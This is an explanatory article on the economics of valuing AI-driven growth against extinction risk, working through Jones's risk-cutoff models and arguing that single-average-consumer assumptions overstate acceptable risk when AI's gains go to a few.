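# One average consumer or many unequal ones: valuing AI's gains against a shared risk of extinction

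## How do economists work out how much extinction risk AI's gains are worth?

Economists who model AI risk weigh the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will make living standards grow much faster against the chance that it will kill everyone. Growth could speed up because machines able to do research might speed up invention itself. The concern about extinction comes from warnings, many of them by AI researchers, that a system more intelligent than humans and pursuing different goals might destroy them. Economists put both possibilities into one calculation to work out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for the sake of the growth.

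Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but faster growth from AI could make a few people enormously richer, chiefly the owners of firms and machines, while most people gain little. Economists nearly always weigh these gains against the risk using models with a single *representative agent*, an imagined consumer who receives average consumption and stands in for the whole population. Such models treat the gain as if it reached everyone. Whether that simplification matters depends on how the calculation works.

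The standard version comes from Stanford economist Charles Jones. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) builds two small models of the choice, and an economics journal published the work as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

### Utility, curvature and the value of a year of life

Both models begin with *utility*, a number for how well off a person is at consumption level c. Utility rises with consumption, but with diminishing returns, so an extra $1,000 a year matters far more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $1 million. The *curvature* of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how fast the returns diminish. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

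Jones uses the formula that most of macroeconomics uses, with one addition, a constant ū:

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for any other γ

In ordinary problems the constant ū wouldn't matter, because adding the same number to the utility of every outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. Here one outcome is death, and a dead person has no consumption to put into the formula, so Jones assigns death a utility of zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but once it is made, ū determines how much better an ordinary life is than death. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative, so without a positive ū every possible life would have lower utility than death.

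The same constant is also a ceiling on utility when γ is above 1. As consumption grows, the negative term shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū, which it would reach only at infinite consumption. With γ at 1 or below, utility grows without limit as consumption does. Most of the disagreement between optimistic and cautious results in this literature comes from that difference.

To pin down ū, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. The measure is the *value of a life-year*:

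v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The top of the fraction is the utility a person loses by missing a year of life. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts that loss into dollars, and dividing by c converts it into years of that person's own consumption. When judging safety rules, American regulators typically value the life of an average person at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in Jones's calibration is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and v = 6 for the average American today. If today's average consumption counts as 1, then ū has to be 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

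The value of a life-year rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. Under log utility, it rises slowly with consumption c, as 6 + log c. Under γ = 2, it rises linearly, as 7c − 1.

The *social planner* is an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's utility, gives future years less weight using a discount rate ρ (rho), and chooses the option with the highest expected total.

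### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, society chooses only how long to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. Running it for T years raises consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, at the start, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

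A constant yearly utility, discounted at rate ρ, has a present value of u(c)/ρ. (At a 2 percent discount rate, all of the future is worth fifty years of the present.) With N people, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Now suppose the planner considers running the AI a little longer. Per extra year, there is a probability δ that N people each lose a stream of life worth u(c)/ρ. Against that, each person's consumption rises by g × c, and each unit of the increase adds u′(c) to utility, again in every future year. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as

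δ × (N/ρ) × u(c) ≤ g × (N/ρ) × u′(c) × c

Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c gives δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) on the left and g × (N/ρ) on the right. The factor N/ρ is on both sides, so it cancels.

The size and make-up of the population cancel out of the equation because, as Jones puts it, "The N people each benefit from the higher growth and each suffer the loss". This works because the same N people, all with the same consumption, appear on both sides. If growth at rate g reached only a tenth of them, the gain would be multiplied by N/10 and the loss still by N, so the AI would have to be ten times safer to be worth running at that level of consumption.

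With everyone alike, the rule that remains is

v(c) = g/δ

The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, then switch it off permanently. Neither the population nor the discount rate affects when to switch it off.

If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American rate, and brings an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the ratio g/δ is 10. The planner therefore keeps using AI until the value of a life-year rises from 6 to 10. Under log utility, log c must rise by 4, which means consumption 55 times today's. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. The planner thus accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a two-in-three chance of consuming 55 times as much.

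With γ = 2, the planner reaches the same target of 10 much sooner. Solving 7c − 1 = 10 gives consumption of 1.57 times today's level, which takes four and a half years to reach and carries a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2 percent.

These answers are sensitive to both the yearly risk, δ, and the growth rate, g. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. A change in δ that no expert could detect thus moves the recommendation from 40 years of operation to none. Jones says the two values of δ are "completely made up" and serve only as illustrations. If AI delivered 30 percent growth at 1 percent annual risk, the planner would run it until a life-year was worth 30 years of consumption. Under log utility, that means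 80 years of operation, a 55 percent chance of extinction, and consumption some 26 billion times today's, which is hard to accept as advice. Under γ = 2, it means five years of operation and a risk just under 5 percent.

The model also credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway, because consumption stays constant whenever the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post that works through Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year after the switch-off and spreads the risk over time. In the most affected case, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15. When curvature is high, the change is small because the planner would have stopped early anyway.

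### The largest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model drops the invented yearly risk and instead solves for the *risk cutoff*, δ*, the largest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI still raises expected social welfare. Readers can then compare the cutoff with their own estimate of the actual risk.

The model is also closer to real time. People enter the population at a birth rate b and die at a rate m, and consumption per person grows at a steady rate for ever. Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's utility over all future years:

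U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N_t × u(c_t) dt

For γ above 1 this sum has an exact solution. Writing r for ρ − b + m, the effective discount rate once births and deaths are in the account, and setting consumption today to 1,

U(g) = N₀ × [ ū/r − 1/((γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)) ]

The first term in the brackets is what life would be worth if everyone were at the utility ceiling forever. The second is the shortfall from having only finite consumption. The only effect of faster growth in this model is to reduce that shortfall.

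Adopting AI raises the growth rate permanently but carries a probability δ, settled at once, that everyone dies and welfare is zero. The planner adopts if U(without AI) is less than (1 − δ) × U(with AI). The cutoff is the value of δ at which the two are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

The starting population N₀ cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. As before, it multiplies both because everyone in the world with AI has the same consumption path and the same risk of losing it.

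Jones's calibration assumes growth of 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it. The death rate is 1 percent a year and ρ − b is 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. When γ = 2, life at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350 per person. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With AI, it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), about 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The faster growth therefore adds less than 17 units, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would add only 25 units, which would raise the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

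| Curvature γ | Cutoff δ*, AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff δ*, AI brings infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones keeps death rates fixed in these cases. When AI also lengthens life, the cutoffs rise steeply.

The 7.1 percent cutoff is one-seventh multiplied by about one-half. Today's utility is 6 out of a possible 7, so one-seventh of the maximum remains to be gained. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that anyway, in discounted terms, which leaves one-fourteenth. The cutoff is small because Americans with average consumption already get most of the utility that consumption can give them, and would get more even without AI.

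None of this holds at γ = 1 or below, where infinite consumption brings infinite utility and the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to favour γ above 1. Evidence from household behaviour also supports γ above 1, though often below 2. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate. Jones does not report that case, but the formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth and about 17 percent for infinite consumption. Small changes in γ between 1 and 2 make a large difference to the cutoff.

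The value of a life-year, set at six, has a smaller effect. Using four instead would raise the γ = 2 cutoff for 10 percent growth from 4.9 percent to 6.9 percent. A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, at least where utility has a ceiling. When Jones reduces the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the γ = 2 cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the rate does. This is because endless ordinary growth would bring utility close to the ceiling anyway, and extinction would lose that future.

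### Later models keep the single consumer

Jones's framework has drawn a good deal of further work, and nearly all of it keeps one consumer or one planner.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is the most closely related study. It examines how much risk a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate from AI systems that take over the running of the economy. It allows for extinction either immediately or years after the takeover, and considers growth rates of up to 40 percent. Its general welfare formula has one parameter for the weight on population size and another for inequality aversion. The calculations leave out inequality aversion, so the distribution of consumption doesn't affect the results, and population enters only through the discount rate.

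Their planner is much more cautious than Jones's. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 1.5, the planner tolerates a probability of immediate extinction of about 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. (The paper's text misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but its table has the correct figure.) The tolerable risk is 45 percent at γ = 1 and about one in 87,000 at γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mainly because of where they set the zero of utility, and growth rates have little to do with it. Instead of using a separate constant ū, they place zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their tabulated results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5 this makes a year of life worth some 430 years of consumption, while Jones's figure, based on what regulators pay to save lives, is 6. Using 6 instead, with everything else in the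 example unchanged, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their very low figures at γ above 1 are therefore only as well supported as their choice of zero point. Growiec and Prettner say that the results need "due caution", chiefly because nobody knows whether the curvature that describes how individuals spread their spending over time also describes humanity's attitude to extinction.

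A companion paper by the same two economists, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), adds up the welfare of an entire population of identical people under a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner discounts the future at the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate, and no term accounts for inequality.

Jones went on to ask how much society should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. The model in Jones (2025), *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, opens with "a representative agent" who divides income between consumption and safety. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

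s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

The first factor is the percentage fall in extinction risk from a 1 percent rise in spending. The last is the same $10 million value of a life divided by a newer consumption figure of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for the first factor and 1 percent for the risk, the product is 1.8 percent of GDP. In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend under baseline assumptions is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. The average across ten million simulations with varying assumptions is 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount is nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Everyone in the model is an American with the average income, and each pays the same for safety.

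In the same paper, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. At either estimate, the cutoffs above would rule out AI that brings only 10 percent growth if γ = 2 but permit it under log utility.

Other work examines whether there is a trade-off at all. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who chooses each year how much consumption to give up for safety while technology advances and grows more dangerous. As people get richer, they care less about the next dollar and more about staying alive, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Welfare is again one stream of utility from one level of consumption.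 According to a footnote, this can be read as either the expected utility of a "representative household" or the total utility of a growing population, and everyone consumes the same amount in both cases.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also point out that the existing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. This objection applies to Jones's second model, in which the world without AI faces no extinction risk. If dangerous technologies already exist and AI would help to contain them, U(without AI) is too high and the true cutoff is above the one Jones reports. The correction doesn't change how population is treated, since the added danger and the added safety would both fall on everyone.

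Research from the past year has not changed the pattern much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies limits on how fast an AI company may advance, and measures customers' loss from a slowdown as a single total value of services. It reports that loss alongside the risk of catastrophe without converting one into the other, so it gives no acceptable level of risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) comes closest to an exception. It is a model of share prices that AI agents wrote to a specification by Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board, and it separates an ordinary household from the owners of private AI firms. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half while the household's own consumption falls by a quarter, and the leap may also bring extinction. The model has the elements needed for a cutoff that depends on who gains, but Chen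 uses them to explain why AI shares are expensive and does not compute one.

### A static version for comparing outcomes

Growth rates, birth rates and discounting all affect Jones's exact figures, but a much smaller model is enough to show what happens when people gain by different amounts. Suppose that consumption is constant for ever, at one level without AI and at another with it. Average consumption without AI is 1, a life-year at that level is worth 6, and death has a utility of zero. Then

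u(c) = 6 + log c, when γ = 1

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, when γ = 2

Because every year is the same, the discount rate multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels along with the population. Without AI each person has a utility of 6. If AI would raise everyone's consumption to c, the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 6/u(c)

| Everyone's consumption with AI | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% |
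| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| 55 times | 40.0% | 14.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% |

The γ = 2 figure for infinite consumption is 14.3 percent, twice the 7.1 percent in Jones's second model, because the static version has no ordinary growth if society declines the AI. The row for 55 times today's consumption also differs from the first model, where a planner with log utility stopped at that level with a total risk of one in three. That planner could stop at any moment and did so when the next year was no longer worth its risk, while a planner who must take or leave the whole package will accept a total risk of up to 40 percent.

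When consumption differs between people, the γ = 2 formula gives implausible results for the poorest. Utility is zero at one-seventh of average consumption, about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures, and negative below that, which implies that people that poor would be better off dead. Jones also notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life can hardly be worth less than a year's consumption, since anyone would give up their consumption to stay alive and consume. At γ = 2, a life-year is worth less than that for anyone consuming less than two-sevenths of the average, about $11,400. With the log formula, the threshold is less than 1 percent of the average.

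## When can one average consumer stand in for everyone?

Jones measures a country's welfare by putting average consumption into the utility formula and multiplying by the number of people. Aggregation theory, a branch of economics, studies when this shortcut is valid. That depends on how the average consumer is used, because one that predicts a country's total spending well can still be a poor guide to whether a change makes its people better off.

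### Predicting total spending

An *Engel curve* shows how a household's spending on some good changes with its income. Suppose poor households spend 40 cents of an extra dollar on food and rich households spend 10 cents. Moving a dollar from a rich household to a poor one then raises food spending by 30 cents while total income stays the same, so a model with one average consumer, which uses only total income, will get food spending wrong. In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when this problem goes away. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) explain, total demand depends on prices and total income alone if and only if, for each good, all households' Engel curves are straight lines with the same slope. This requires households at every income to divide an extra dollar among goods in the same way, but studies of household budgets repeatedly find that they divide it differently.

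Jones's formula meets Gorman's condition for the choice between spending now and spending later. If people share the same γ and discount rate, and can all borrow and lend at the same interest rate, then each spends the same fraction of an extra dollar this year. Total saving therefore doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed, so one consumer can stand in for everyone.

The formula fails the condition when people buy safety. At γ = 2, with average consumption of about $40,000 counted as 1, a year of life is worth v(c) × c = 7c² − c to someone who consumes c, which is not linear in c. To avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year of life, someone consuming $20,000 a year would pay $50 and someone consuming $60,000 would pay $570, for a total of $620. Two people who each consumed the average would pay $240 apiece, or $480 in total. The amount a country would pay for protection against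 extinction therefore depends on how it divides its income as well as on the average.

### A society that shares everything out

Paul Samuelson found another route to a single consumer in 1956. Suppose a society agrees on a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one number. After every change in prices or incomes, it moves money between its members until no further transfer would raise that number. The society's total purchases then look like the choices of one consumer, even if its members have quite different tastes. If the rule is to add up utilities, the utility of this single consumer at total consumption C is

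U(C) = the largest possible value of u(c₁) + u(c₂) + … + u(c_N), given that c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N = C

When everyone has the same concave utility function (one with diminishing returns), the largest value comes from an equal split. The proof is a case of Jensen's inequality and takes three lines. Let m = C/N be the average. A concave curve never rises above any of its tangent lines, so for every person i

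u(cᵢ) ≤ u(m) + u′(m) × (cᵢ − m)

Now add this up over all N people. The differences cᵢ − m sum to zero, because m is the average, and so the last term disappears:

u(c₁) + u(c₂) + … + u(c_N) ≤ N × u(m)

For any γ above zero the curve really does bend, and the two sides are equal only if everyone consumes exactly m.

Jones uses the right-hand side, N × u(m), for welfare. It is the highest welfare that a given total of consumption can produce, so using it to value the gains from AI assumes that the gains reach everyone equally and that sharing them out costs nothing. These assumptions are easy to miss because consumption in the equations has no subscript for the individual consumer.

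Two people each consume 1, and AI raises their total consumption from 2 to 20. With log utility, total utility rises by 4.6 if each gets 10, but by only 2.9 if one stays at 1 and the other goes to 19. At γ = 2, the gains are 1.8 and 0.95. The loss from inequality can also be measured in consumption, using the *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the consumption level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For the pair consuming 1 and 19, it is 4.4 with log utility and 1.9 at γ = 2, although their average is 10.

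The proof holds the total fixed. If the taxes needed for an equal split discouraged work or investment, there would be less to split, and the best feasible distribution would leave some inequality. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so it doesn't cover people who need more than others to live equally well, such as some disabled people.

### Weights that leave the distribution alone

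A planner who doesn't want to recommend redistribution can count people's utilities unequally. Takashi Negishi showed that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, 1/u′(c). With Jones's formula the weight is c^γ, so at γ = 2 someone who consumes three times as much as a neighbour counts nine times as much. An extra dollar then adds u′(c)/u′(c) = 1 to the total whoever receives it, so the planner has no reason to move money from rich to poor and values a gain that goes entirely to the rich as much as an equal gain that everybody shares.

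These weights have been used mainly in climate economics. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) explains why. Integrated assessment models combine the world economy and the climate to find the climate policy that maximises welfare. Without the weights, maximising welfare in a model with several regions would mean equalising incomes across the world, because a dollar does more good in a poor region than in a rich one. To prevent this, modellers run the model once with no transfers between regions, compute the weights for each period from the result, and run it again with the weights. One team justified this by arguing that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Stanton objects that the modellers apply diminishing returns when comparing generations but not when comparing regions, and that few users of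 the models know this.

Fixed weights also imply fixed shares of consumption. If a planner maximises a weighted sum of Jones's utilities, each person's consumption is proportional to their weight raised to the power 1/γ, however large the total. One set of weights can therefore describe an economy only while people's shares stay the same. If AI moves a large part of national income from workers to capital owners, the old weights will no longer fit. A planner who switches to weights that fit the new economy accepts its distribution without judging it.

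In a sum that uses Negishi weights, losing a year of life counts as u(c)/u′(c), the dollar value of that year. That value is $50,000 for the poorer of the two people above and $570,000 for the richer, so a planner using these weights would treat the richer person's death as about eleven times as bad.

### An average consumer who disagrees with everyone

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that the single average consumer "deserves a decent burial". Two of his objections bear directly on weighing AI's gains against its risks.

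One problem is that a policy may change the distribution on which the average consumer depends. Kirman takes an example from a study of margin requirements, the rules on how much of their own money investors must put up when they buy shares on credit. Such rules bind only some investors. After the rules change, an economist can still construct a single consumer who fits the totals, but it will be a different consumer, and predictions based on the old one will be misleading.

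The other objection is that the average consumer may prefer a situation that every real person rejects. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984, with two people who receive fixed shares of total income and face two combinations of prices and incomes. An artificial consumer who reproduces the pair's combined purchases in both situations prefers the first, but both real people are better off in the second. This can happen because an economist fits the artificial consumer to total purchases, and different individual choices, with different consequences for each person, can add up to the same totals.

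Jerison's case relies on changing prices, but the same reversal can occur in Jones's gamble, which has one good and no prices. Suppose again that one person consumes $20,000 and another $60,000, with γ = 2. An AI would give the richer person another $5,600 a year and the poorer person nothing, with a 1 percent chance of killing both. Average consumption would rise from $40,000 to $42,800. The average consumer's expected utility would rise from 6 to 6.005, so the average consumer would accept. The richer person's would fall from 6.333 to 6.326 and the poorer person's from 5 to 4.95, so both would refuse. The average consumer is poorer than the one person who gains, and so more willing to risk death for more money.

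Later results make the conditions for a valid average consumer look stricter still. According to Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, a single agent inherits the structure of the population's preferences only if individual utility is linear in what people receive. Here that means γ = 0, the one case in which Jensen's inequality becomes an equality and distribution does not affect total utility. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of different workers who could not fully insure themselves, then looked for a single household whose choices would reproduce the economy's totals. The household needed utility that was non-concave or shifted over time, though no worker in the model had such utility. This raises doubts about estimates of γ that come from fitting one household to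 national totals, and Jones's cutoffs depend more on γ than on any other number.

Defenders of the single consumer can reply that the simplification is harmless when distribution barely changes. Kirman lists special cases in which it works, including one where people divide their spending in the same way at every income and relative incomes stay fixed. If everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage, the equally distributed equivalent rises by that percentage too, so average growth correctly measures the improvement in welfare, at least when nobody's survival is at stake.

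There is also evidence that inequality matters little for predicting totals. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built a model economy with a realistic spread of wealth and found that its total output and investment behaved almost as they would with one consumer. Families in the model affect one another only through wages and the return on capital, which depend on total capital and employment. Robert Lucas, the best-known user of the single consumer for measuring welfare, wrote that differences between households hardly matter for the behaviour of totals, but that for individual behaviour and welfare "heterogeneity is everything". Economists in three fields have measured how much these differences matter by replacing one consumer with many and recomputing the answer.

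### The cost of recessions

In 1987 Lucas asked what fraction of consumption an average person would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the ups and downs of the economy. The answer is approximately ½γσ², where γ is the person's relative risk aversion and σ² is the variance of consumption around its trend. Barlevy (2005) reports Lucas's original estimate as 0.008 percent. *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 lecture by Lucas, repeated the exercise with American data for 1947 to 2001. The standard deviation of consumption around its trend was 3.2 percent, so with log utility (γ = 1) the fraction is ½ × 0.032², or about 0.05 percent. That is about $20 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. Lucas concluded that managing the business cycle better would bring almost no further gain.

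But recessions put some people out of work rather than cutting everyone's consumption by the same small percentage. *On the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell and Smith, 1999) uses a model with many households to measure the gain from ending business cycles. The households lose and find jobs, can't insure against unemployment, and differ in how patiently they save, so the richest 5 percent own 54 percent of the wealth (the American figure was 51 percent). In the version that Lucas reports, ending the cycle is worth 0.1 percent of consumption on average, which is twice the one-consumer figure but still tiny. Poor unemployed people gain the equivalent of a permanent 4 percent rise in consumption, and the very rich gain as much as 2 percent, while a large group in the middle loses slightly.

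So adding inequality to the model changed the average little, but changing how recessions hit individuals changed it a lot. *The Welfare Cost of Business Cycles Revisited* (2000) let workers' fortunes diverge more in recessions, as data on American households suggested they do, and made some of the earnings losses last. A recession that is mild for the country then becomes a severe and lasting loss for a few people. The estimated gain from ending the business cycle was ten times Lucas's original one. Lucas replied that much of the increase came from young workers who couldn't borrow, whose families would help them in practice, and he accepted at most about a fivefold increase.

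Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles*, also started from an economy that matched the American distribution of wealth and the rates at which people move in and out of work. Their benchmark gain from eliminating business cycles was a little more than ten times Lucas's 1987 figure. Then they separated long-term from short-term unemployment, giving the long-term unemployed lower benefits and poor job prospects that got worse in recessions. The average gain rose to as much as 1 percent of consumption. The very poor gained far more, around 30 percent for some of the long-term unemployed, while the middle class gained much less.

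Lucas's formula gives 0.05 percent of consumption at γ = 1 and 0.2 percent at γ = 4, the top of the range that economists then used. The 1 percent figure is well above both, so changing the model's structure raised the estimate more than any curvature Lucas thought credible. Curvature beyond that range can raise it further. Thomas Tallarini got 10 percent by raising the average person's aversion to risk to about 100, which explains the high returns on shares. Lucas pointed out that nobody has found such extreme caution in people's choices of insurance or risky jobs.

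### Climate damage

Climate economists have long argued over the rate at which to discount the future. The British government's 2006 Stern Review used a rate of 0.1 percent a year for pure impatience and a utility curvature of 1. It recommended far more urgent cuts in emissions than William Nordhaus did using values of 1.5 percent and 2.

In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) kept Nordhaus's values but changed how his regional model, RICE, represents people. RICE divides the world into 12 regions and gives everyone in a region the regional average consumption. Dennig and colleagues used World Bank data to split each region into five equally large income groups. They also dropped the Negishi weights and ruled out transfers between groups. These changes made the distribution of climate damage matter, and they varied that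 distribution with one parameter, ξ, the income elasticity of damage.

They illustrate ξ with two equally large groups, one earning $4,000 a year and the other $40,000, who together lose 5 percent of their income, or $2,200, in every case. The last two columns below give the total utility loss, calculated from the formulas for γ = 1 and γ = 2, with the first row set to 1.

| How the damage falls | Poorer group loses | Richer group loses | Utility lost, γ = 1 | Utility lost, γ = 2 |
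|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income (ξ = 1) | $200 | $2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally per head (ξ = 0) | $1,100 | $1,100 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| In inverse proportion to income (ξ = −1) | $2,000 | $200 | 6.8 | 17.3 |

In the full model, if damage is proportional to income (ξ = 1), the carbon price is very close to the one RICE gives with no inequality inside regions. If damage is equal per head (ξ = 0), the price is much higher. With ξ = −1, the best price is about the same as RICE gives under Stern's assumptions. So if damage falls hard enough on the poor, the choice between one consumer per region and five matters as much as the dispute over discounting. There is little evidence on how damage is distributed, but Dennig and colleagues think ξ is probably below 1, and cite an estimate of 0.4 for tropical storms.

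Averages also hid outright decline. With ξ = −1, the poorest fifth of Africans see no lasting growth even under the policy that is best in the one-consumer version.

Dennig and colleagues then asked how much redistribution would make the one-consumer answer correct. They added a flat tax on consumption in every region, returned the revenue in equal amounts per person, and assumed that the tax did not discourage work. When damage was equal per person, the tax had to reach 65 percent before the carbon price fell to the one-consumer level.

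Inequality doesn't always raise the best carbon price. If the poor paid more than their share of the cost of cutting emissions, because energy takes a larger part of their budgets, the best price would be lower. With zero curvature, distribution would have no effect.

Economists were weighting climate damage by income before 2015. The teams behind the three main climate-cost models had published estimates that gave more weight to losses in poor regions, and Britain had used such an estimate in its regulations in the early 2000s. Dennig and colleagues added inequality within regions. The newest work examines the weights themselves. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), Simon Lang of ETH Zurich uses theory and simulations with RICE to study how the best carbon price changes when a planner replaces Negishi weights with others. Lang calls the discount rate a kind of welfare weight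 across time, and finds it surprising that economists have studied the weights across regions so much less.

### Gains from trade

Opening a country to trade is perhaps the closest of the three to the economics of AI, since it raises total income and can widen the gap between rich and poor. Economists usually value it with the *compensation test*, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could pay the losers and still gain, even if they never do pay. Under this test, only average income matters. Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki (2017), in *Globalization, inequality and welfare*, object that the winners may never pay, and that payment through the tax system discourages work. They measure welfare as D × R, where R is average real income and D is the equally distributed equivalent divided by the average. D is 1 when everyone has the same income and falls as incomes spread out.

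They first computed D for the United States from a sample of about 150,000 tax returns a year and official figures on taxes and benefits. With log utility, D fell from 0.757 in 1979 to 0.587 in 2007. Average real income grew by 1.31 percent a year, or 1.15 percent after allowing for the extra work people did. Including D lowers welfare growth to 0.24 percent a year. That is a gain of about 7 percent over the 28 years, compared with 38 percent for a planner who ignores distribution.

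Curvature has a large effect on these figures. At a curvature of 0.5, welfare grew by 0.64 percent a year, but at 1.5 it shrank by 0.46 percent. At 2 it shrank by 4.23 percent, though that result depends heavily on the very lowest incomes in the tax data. With one consumer, growth is 1.15 percent a year at every curvature. Curvature therefore matters only when people differ, so its effect can't be ranked here against that of the model's structure.

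To isolate the effect of trade, Antràs and colleagues built a model in which each worker supplies a distinct task and selling abroad carries a fixed cost, so only the most productive workers export. Trade makes everyone in the model better off, and the highest earners gain most. By the compensation test, the gain from trade at 2007 levels, compared with no trade, is 3.2 percent. With log utility, the increase in inequality reduces that gain by 23 percent, to about 2.5 percent. They calculated separately that the gains would be around 15 percent larger if redistribution cost nothing.

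In this part of the study, moving from one consumer to many mattered more than the exact curvature of utility. A curvature of 0.5 removed 10 to 20 percent of the gain, and a curvature of 2 removed at most about a third. How taxes responded to trade mattered far more. When taxes in the model became less progressive as trade grew, as they did in the United States over those years, inequality reduced the gain by 56 percent at log utility.

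Even then, some gain remained. Antràs and colleagues point out that this is partly because nobody in their model loses from trade. If some people did lose, a planner sufficiently averse to inequality would count trade as harmful overall. AI that carries a risk of extinction produces losers, because people who receive little of the gain still bear the full risk.

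## How much does acceptable risk fall when the gains go to a few?

Jones's risk cutoff depends on the utility of average consumption. When people gain different amounts, it should depend on their average utility instead. The equally distributed equivalent is the consumption level that would give the same average utility if everyone had it, so it can replace average consumption in Jones's formula.

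### Replacing average consumption

The British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the measure in a 1970 paper on inequality. According to Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright's *Anthony Barnes Atkinson* (2018), he made clear that no index of inequality is purely statistical. Every index gives more weight to the top, the middle or the bottom of the distribution, and so contains a judgement about whose income matters more. Atkinson expressed that judgement as a single number, *inequality aversion*, written ε (epsilon).

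Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, describes the method in terms of an independent judge. The judge values an income of c at c^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or at log c when ε = 1, and averages these values over everyone. Setting the judge's value of the equally distributed equivalent, written ĉ here, equal to that average gives

ĉ = [ (c₁^(1−ε) + c₂^(1−ε) + … + c_N^(1−ε)) / N ]^(1/(1−ε))

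When ε = 0, ĉ is the ordinary average. When ε = 1 it is the geometric mean, and when ε = 2 it is the harmonic mean, which is N divided by the sum of 1/c over everyone. As ε rises, ĉ moves closer to the income of the poorest person. Atkinson's index of inequality is the percentage by which ĉ falls short of the average.

The judge's formula has the same form as the utility function in the AI models. A planner who adds up people's utilities therefore behaves like a judge with ε = γ, and average utility equals u(ĉ). The constant ū appears on both sides of that equation and cancels, so ĉ doesn't depend on it.

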